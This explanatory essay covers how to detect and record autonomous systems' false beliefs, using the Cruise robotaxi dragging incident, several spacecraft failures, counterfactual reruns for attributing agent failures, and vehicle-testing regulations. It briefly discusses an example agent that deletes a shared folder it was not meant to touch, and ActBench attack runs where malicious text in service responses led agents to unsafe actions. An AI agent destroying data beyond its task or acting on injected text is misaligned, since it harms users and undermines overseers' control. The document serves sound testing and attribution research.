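On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's report is partly redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

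The car at first tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly. Its predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit the pedestrian were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later, and the car's tracking of her became intermittent. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 6.6 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h. The car sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an obstacle it had not reliably identified.

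According to Koopman, Exponent found that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. But in its public summary of the investigation, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". A simple calculation supports Exponent's finding. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would have stopped in 4.2 metres, which leaves about 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond.

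The car's world model was wrong again at impact. The front bumper hit the pedestrian, but the collision-detection software classified the impact as a side collision. It relied on tracking from just before impact, when the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of her. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic. It stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, then moved off 0.05 seconds later with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

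Some of the information needed to correct the belief was available. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The car stopped because of another wrong diagnosis. One of its wheels was spinning on the woman's leg, and the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the law firm's report as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*. (It was the left rear wheel in the quoted passage but the left front in Koopman's timeline.) Without this error, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

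The published accounts do not establish what Cruise had simulated before the crash. Koopman reports that staff used words such as "unrealistic" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. He concludes that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

After the crash, Cruise used driving data and extensive simulation to estimate how often the fault might cause a collision with a risk of serious injury. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives a rate of one every 16 to 160 million km. According to the report, the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this accident.

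At that rate, simulated driving in ordinary traffic is a poor way to find the fault. Testers would need 48 to 480 million km for a 95% chance of seeing it once, assuming the simulator reproduced such collisions at their real frequency. A directed test would require far less simulated driving. It would start with a pedestrian against the front of the car and check that the car stays put after the impact. The simulator would need to model both the contact between the car and the body and the area the lidar cannot cover. The run would also have to continue after the first contact, because the pullover happens later.

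The recall report describes a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, but Koopman cites remote staff who saw her flung onto the hood, and concludes that she was at least partly on it before the car ran over her. A simulation based only on the recall report would start with her in a different position from the one Koopman describes, and might not reproduce the car's mistake of classifying the collision as a side impact.

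### Sensors, assumptions and fault-handling rules

In the last column of the table, the missing terrain and the weak parachute model are investigators' findings. The entries for Tempe and Cruise are inferences from how the software worked.

| Accident | What the sensors delivered | False assumption | Rule that led to the harmful action | What a simulation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Continuous detections with unstable labels | A relabelled object has no past, and a bicycle follows its lane | Delay braking, then avoid hard braking if it cannot prevent the crash | Labels that change during a run |
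| Schiaparelli | A correct radar distance, and a motion reading at its limit | The lander turns steadily while the flag is on | Use the radar without questioning the orientation | Violent swinging and a long-lasting flag, or forced saturation |
| HAKUTO-R | A correct altitude | A large jump means a faulty altimeter | Block the altimeter | The terrain on the new route |
| Cruise | Partial views of the pedestrian | The impact was from the side | Pull over after a side impact | Contact with a pedestrian and the seconds after it |

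No investigation found a broken sensor. Schiaparelli's motion sensor could not measure the fastest swings, and its saturation flag stayed on too long, but the inquiry found no malfunction. Fault-injection tests that only disconnect sensors or add noise would have missed much of what went wrong. Testers also need to supply correct but surprising readings, such as a sudden jump in measured altitude over a cliff, and check that the software doesn't reject them.

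Both spacecraft detected a mismatch with an onboard consistency test but attributed it to the wrong source. A fixed rule about which source to trust would not have solved this. Always trusting the altimeter would have helped HAKUTO-R, but Schiaparelli used its radar and still computed a negative altitude. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommends checking whether results are physically possible. For example, an altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and a radar pointing at the sky would not receive an echo from the ground. These checks would have needed no extra sensors, but they might not have saved HAKUTO-R, because its estimate of zero altitude at the planned landing time was plausible.

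Ground-truth substitution would probably have had a different effect in each accident. HAKUTO-R would very likely have landed with a correct altitude estimate, since the rest of its descent went to plan. Schiaparelli would have had a good chance of landing with a correct orientation estimate, although its final powered descent remained untested. Correctly classifying the impact would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian but would not have prevented the first collision. In Tempe, the effect would have depended on when the substitution began. A steady "pedestrian" label from the first detection might have led the car to brake in time, but the same correction 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late, given the braking that the software allowed.

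## How should a mismatch be recorded and reported?

Investigators of the four accidents had to work with whatever data the machines had stored or transmitted. In a simulator, testers can log everything, but few people will read gigabytes of states and messages, so somebody has to write a summary. If the summary gives only the outcome, readers cannot check whether a false belief held by the agent caused it.

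### What a record should contain

The most important things to record are the ground truth and the agent's world model at the same simulated times, along with any uncertainty the agent stated. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing software agents that act on people's behalf. Its event log numbers events in order and can also store times from several clocks. An observation that arrives late must be added at the end of the log, not inserted at an earlier point. If testers moved a car's delayed radar reading back to the time of measurement, the log would wrongly show that the car had the reading before it arrived.

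Testers should then identify three moments:

- when the world model first differed from the truth in a way that mattered;
- when the difference first changed a decision;
- when a correction could last have prevented the failure.

A better sensor or an onboard monitor would have the time between the first and the last to help. The changed decision can be hard to find because it may be a failure to act. A car that should have braked and didn't sends no unusual command, so testers have to compare the run with a corrected one to see where they diverge.

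The record should also list every rerun, including those that did not prevent the failure, because they help to rule out other causes. Each entry should give the random seed and the versions of the agent, simulator and scenario. Wang and colleagues also fix the version of the evaluator, the set of rules that decides whether a run passes. In the track tests described earlier, a rule that measured from the centre of the car could fail a run in which the pedestrian was 1.5 metres from the car's side.

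### A record of the icy-road run

The table gives a short record for run C of the braking example, in which ice halved the car's braking. The version numbers are invented, and the clock starts when the obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead.

| Entry | Run C |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Hit a stationary obstacle at 12.6 m/s after 5.3 s |
| Ground truth | Speed 20 m/s; ice limits braking to 4 m/s² throughout |
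| World model | Speed and range correct; assumed braking 8 m/s² |
| Stated uncertainty | None for braking, which the planner stores as a single number |
| First divergence | 0 s |
| Decision affected | Kept its speed at 2.25 s (gap 55 m), when the same planner would have braked with the true value; braked at 3.5 s (gap 30 m) |
| Last useful correction | 2.5 s (gap 50 m) |
| Reruns | Unchanged: hits at 12.6 m/s. True range: hits at 12.6 m/s. True grip: stops 5 m short |
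| Seed and versions | No random elements; planner 2.3, simulator 5.1, scenario 17 |
| Cause | The planner assumed twice the braking that the ice allowed |
| Remaining doubt | Does real ice allow 4 m/s²? Could any sensor have revealed the ice by 2.5 s? Would steering have worked? |

"Collision on ice" does not adequately describe the cause, because the car stopped on the same ice once it had the correct grip value. The phrase would also fit a crash where the planner knew the grip but braked late, one where a bend hid the obstacle until it was too late to stop, or one where the simulated ice was more slippery than any real ice. Engineers would have to change the planner in the first case, the car's speed in the second and the simulator in the third.

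The recorded times also narrow the possible fixes. The car's first evidence of poor grip came at 3.5 seconds, when it braked and slowed less than expected. That was a second too late for braking to prevent the crash, so a monitor that only compares expected and actual deceleration would not have helped. The car needed to estimate the grip earlier or drive more slowly in freezing weather.

The question about steering belongs in the record because this planner could only brake. On this ice, moving 2 metres sideways would take about 20 metres of road, so a car that could steer might still have passed the obstacle after 3.5 seconds if the next lane was free.

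### What the main displays can hide

A top-down map can show true objects as outlines and perceived objects as filled boxes. Overlaying them makes a half-metre offset easy to see, but on a crowded street the boxes cover one another, and a phantom object close to a real car may look like a badly placed detection. Two maps side by side make missing and extra objects clearer but small offsets harder to judge. Both layouts usually show a perceived object only if its probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a pedestrian to whom the car assigns a 40% probability looks the same as one it has missed completely.

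Neither map would show the mismatch in run C. The car located the obstacle correctly throughout, so the box would fit the outline in every frame until the crash. To show the mismatch, testers would have to print the assumed and true braking next to the map.

A shared timeline has one row each for the truth, the observations, the beliefs and the actions, all on the same clock. It shows changes well, such as the unstable labels in the Tempe crash. But a timeline that samples the log once a second can miss a half-second gap in detection, long enough for a planner to plot a new path through a pedestrian. A timeline also draws attention to the first mismatch, which may have been harmless.

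The third display plots the error over time against a band that extends two of the agent's reported standard deviations on either side of zero. If the agent reports its uncertainty correctly and its errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of the errors fall inside the band. As with NEES, an agent can stay within the bounds by overstating its uncertainty. Its errors can also stay inside the band but all fall on one side of zero, which suggests a bias.

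The plot is least useful for the most serious errors. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no estimated position for them, so there is no error to plot and the line stops. Testers should mark such gaps as missed detections, or readers may think nothing went wrong during them. The plot for run C would have no uncertainty band, because the planner produced no uncertainty estimate for its braking.

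### A proposed standard of evidence

Testers can record a cause for run C because they changed the suspected belief and ran the test again. Explanations of why language-model agents fail often have weaker support because a person or another model chooses a label after reading the finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), both at Salesforce, propose a stricter standard in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that a label chosen this way cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

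They want anyone who blames an agent's history to restore the agent and its environment to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue. This is a counterfactual rerun that starts in the middle. They describe four kinds of change, which the earlier example of an agent that deletes a shared folder can illustrate:

- Correct the agent's note that the folder is temporary. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, the false note was a cause.
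- Keep the note word for word, but present it as coming from a user or a tool.
- Replace the history with harmless text of the same length, to test whether the length of the log was the problem.
- Insert a false note into a run that had none.

The source of a wrong claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to messages from users, tools or memory. This raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

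To measure the full effect of the false note, testers also have to restart the run before the agent's first deletion. If they restart after the agent has deleted half the folder, correcting the note leaves it in a situation that a well-informed agent would not have created.

One of the paper's two supporting measurements uses 24,000 recorded runs from ActBench, a collection of safety tests for software agents. In 84.9% of the classifiable runs where an attack led to an unsafe action, the malicious text had arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the classified tasks put the text there in the first place, so the high share isn't itself evidence that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.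 The data therefore don't show whether the route made any difference.

The other measurement tests reruns themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points, restored it and let a fixed script continue, using tools that failed at random and no language model. Five restored copies matched one another at all 24 points, but the restored run differed from the original at 9 points with a 5% tool failure rate and at 20 points with a 20% rate.

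The saved data matched the original exactly but omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted the sequence. Once the researchers saved the position as well, every difference disappeared. The final grade was the same in all cases, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

The same fault could mislead testers of a driverless car. If they restore a run halfway and correct one belief, the car may also receive different sensor noise, and that noise, rather than the correction, may prevent the crash. A record therefore needs to include the position in each random sequence as well as the seed. Testers should also restore the run with nothing changed and check that it reproduces the original crash. Checking that restored copies match each other is not enough, since they may all have the same fault.

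Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose two rules:

1. A claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should come with reruns in which that thing is removed, replaced or attributed to another source. Testers should repeat the reruns unless they have shown that replay is exact. Alternatively, they may use an automatic method of attribution that has been checked against a representative set of such reruns, with its uncertainty reported. Any other attribution counts as unverified by intervention.
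2. Before interpreting the reruns, testers should report how closely a restored run with an unedited history matches the original.

Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. In a very small check, one such model received identical requests with identical seeds, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. Without exact replay, testers would need to run each version many times and compare the two sets of results.

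Neither measurement applies the proposed standard, so the paper doesn't show that following it would change any published explanation. The argument for reruns is mainly logical. The attribution theorem described earlier supports it by showing that records alone are not enough, in general, to divide the blame between an agent's decisions and its world model. The standard requires more than is necessary when the decision rule is known and simple, as it is for the braking car.

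### Contributing and contested causes

A rerun can show that a failure had several causes, so the record needs to allow for more than one. Wang and colleagues sort failures into nine categories: agent, authority, contract, world model, environment, substrate, evaluator, governance and human proxy. The substrate is whatever the test runs on, such as a simulator or real hardware, and a human proxy is software that plays a person's part. Reviewers can name one primary cause and others that contributed.

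Reviewers can also leave a case contested. If two company databases conflict about whether a shipment took place, reviewers don't have to say whether the agent succeeded or failed. Later evidence goes into the log as a new entry, and the old entry stays. Marking a case as contested would be useful for a real event like the Cruise crash, since the published accounts differ on where the pedestrian was just before the car ran over her.

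The paper's "world model" category refers to faults in the test's model of the world rather than the agent's. In its example, a travel agent fails because the test's designers left out a valid rule about accessibility, so the failure resembles a simulator artefact. The false assumption about grip in run C would count as an "agent" failure, and so would a planner's decision to ignore a correct grip estimate. Testers who want to separate beliefs from decisions would have to divide the "agent" category further.

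The scheme is also untested. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with constructed examples and do not measure whether different reviewers would choose the same categories. Reviewers can disagree even with written instructions. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents classify 41 papers on agent failures by type of intervention, they agreed on 32. All nine disagreements concerned the same category boundary, which only one of the agents had written down beforehand.

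### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for automated driving, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system doesn't perform well enough, for example when a working detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO 34502, from the same year, sets out a framework for scenario-based testing and groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, traffic or vehicle control. Run C would probably count as a vehicle-control scenario because of the ice. A record with only that category would be little better than "collision on ice", because it would leave out what the car assumed about the conditions.

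European Union law also recognises false beliefs as a hazard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes "false/missed detection" among the insufficiencies that can make a vehicle unsafe without a fault. Its requirements for virtual testing match several entries in the record above. Manufacturers must:

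- store every version of the simulation tools that they use to produce data for certification;
- trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it;
- make sure that they can rerun random models with identical results;
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary.

These rules are in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking, but did not change the part on virtual testing.

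This part requires comparing the simulator with the real world. Manufacturers may, for example, compare detection rates or the moment when braking starts in simulated and real tests. A good match suggests that the simulator reproduces the car's errors, but doesn't show which error caused a particular crash. The track tests measure the car's behaviour. In one, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. A car that mistook the lid for a solid obstacle but braked gently could still stay within that limit.

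The United Nations is introducing similar rules for a larger group of countries. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

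According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore use comparisons of the agent's world model with ground truth as evidence in its safety case. The same source summarises a proposed amendment to a companion UN text that would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

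US crash reporting covers only real roads. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, has applied since June 2025. It requires companies to report a crash that meets certain conditions if the automated system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They must report within five days if, for example, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian.

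According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies must update a report when they learn something materially new about certain items, including the vehicle's movement before the crash, the availability of data and a written narrative. None of the listed items is specifically about the software's world model. A company could describe an error in that model in the narrative, but NHTSA lets companies ask to keep both the narrative and the automated system's version confidential.

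The EU's requirements for virtual testing and the US order's reporting criteria do not oblige a company to compare the car's world model with ground truth. The EU requires manufacturers to report crashes and other safety problems in service, but they submit the periodic data as totals per hour or kilometre, which cannot show any one car's world model. Authorities may request the supporting data, so they could ask a company that has kept a full record to produce it.
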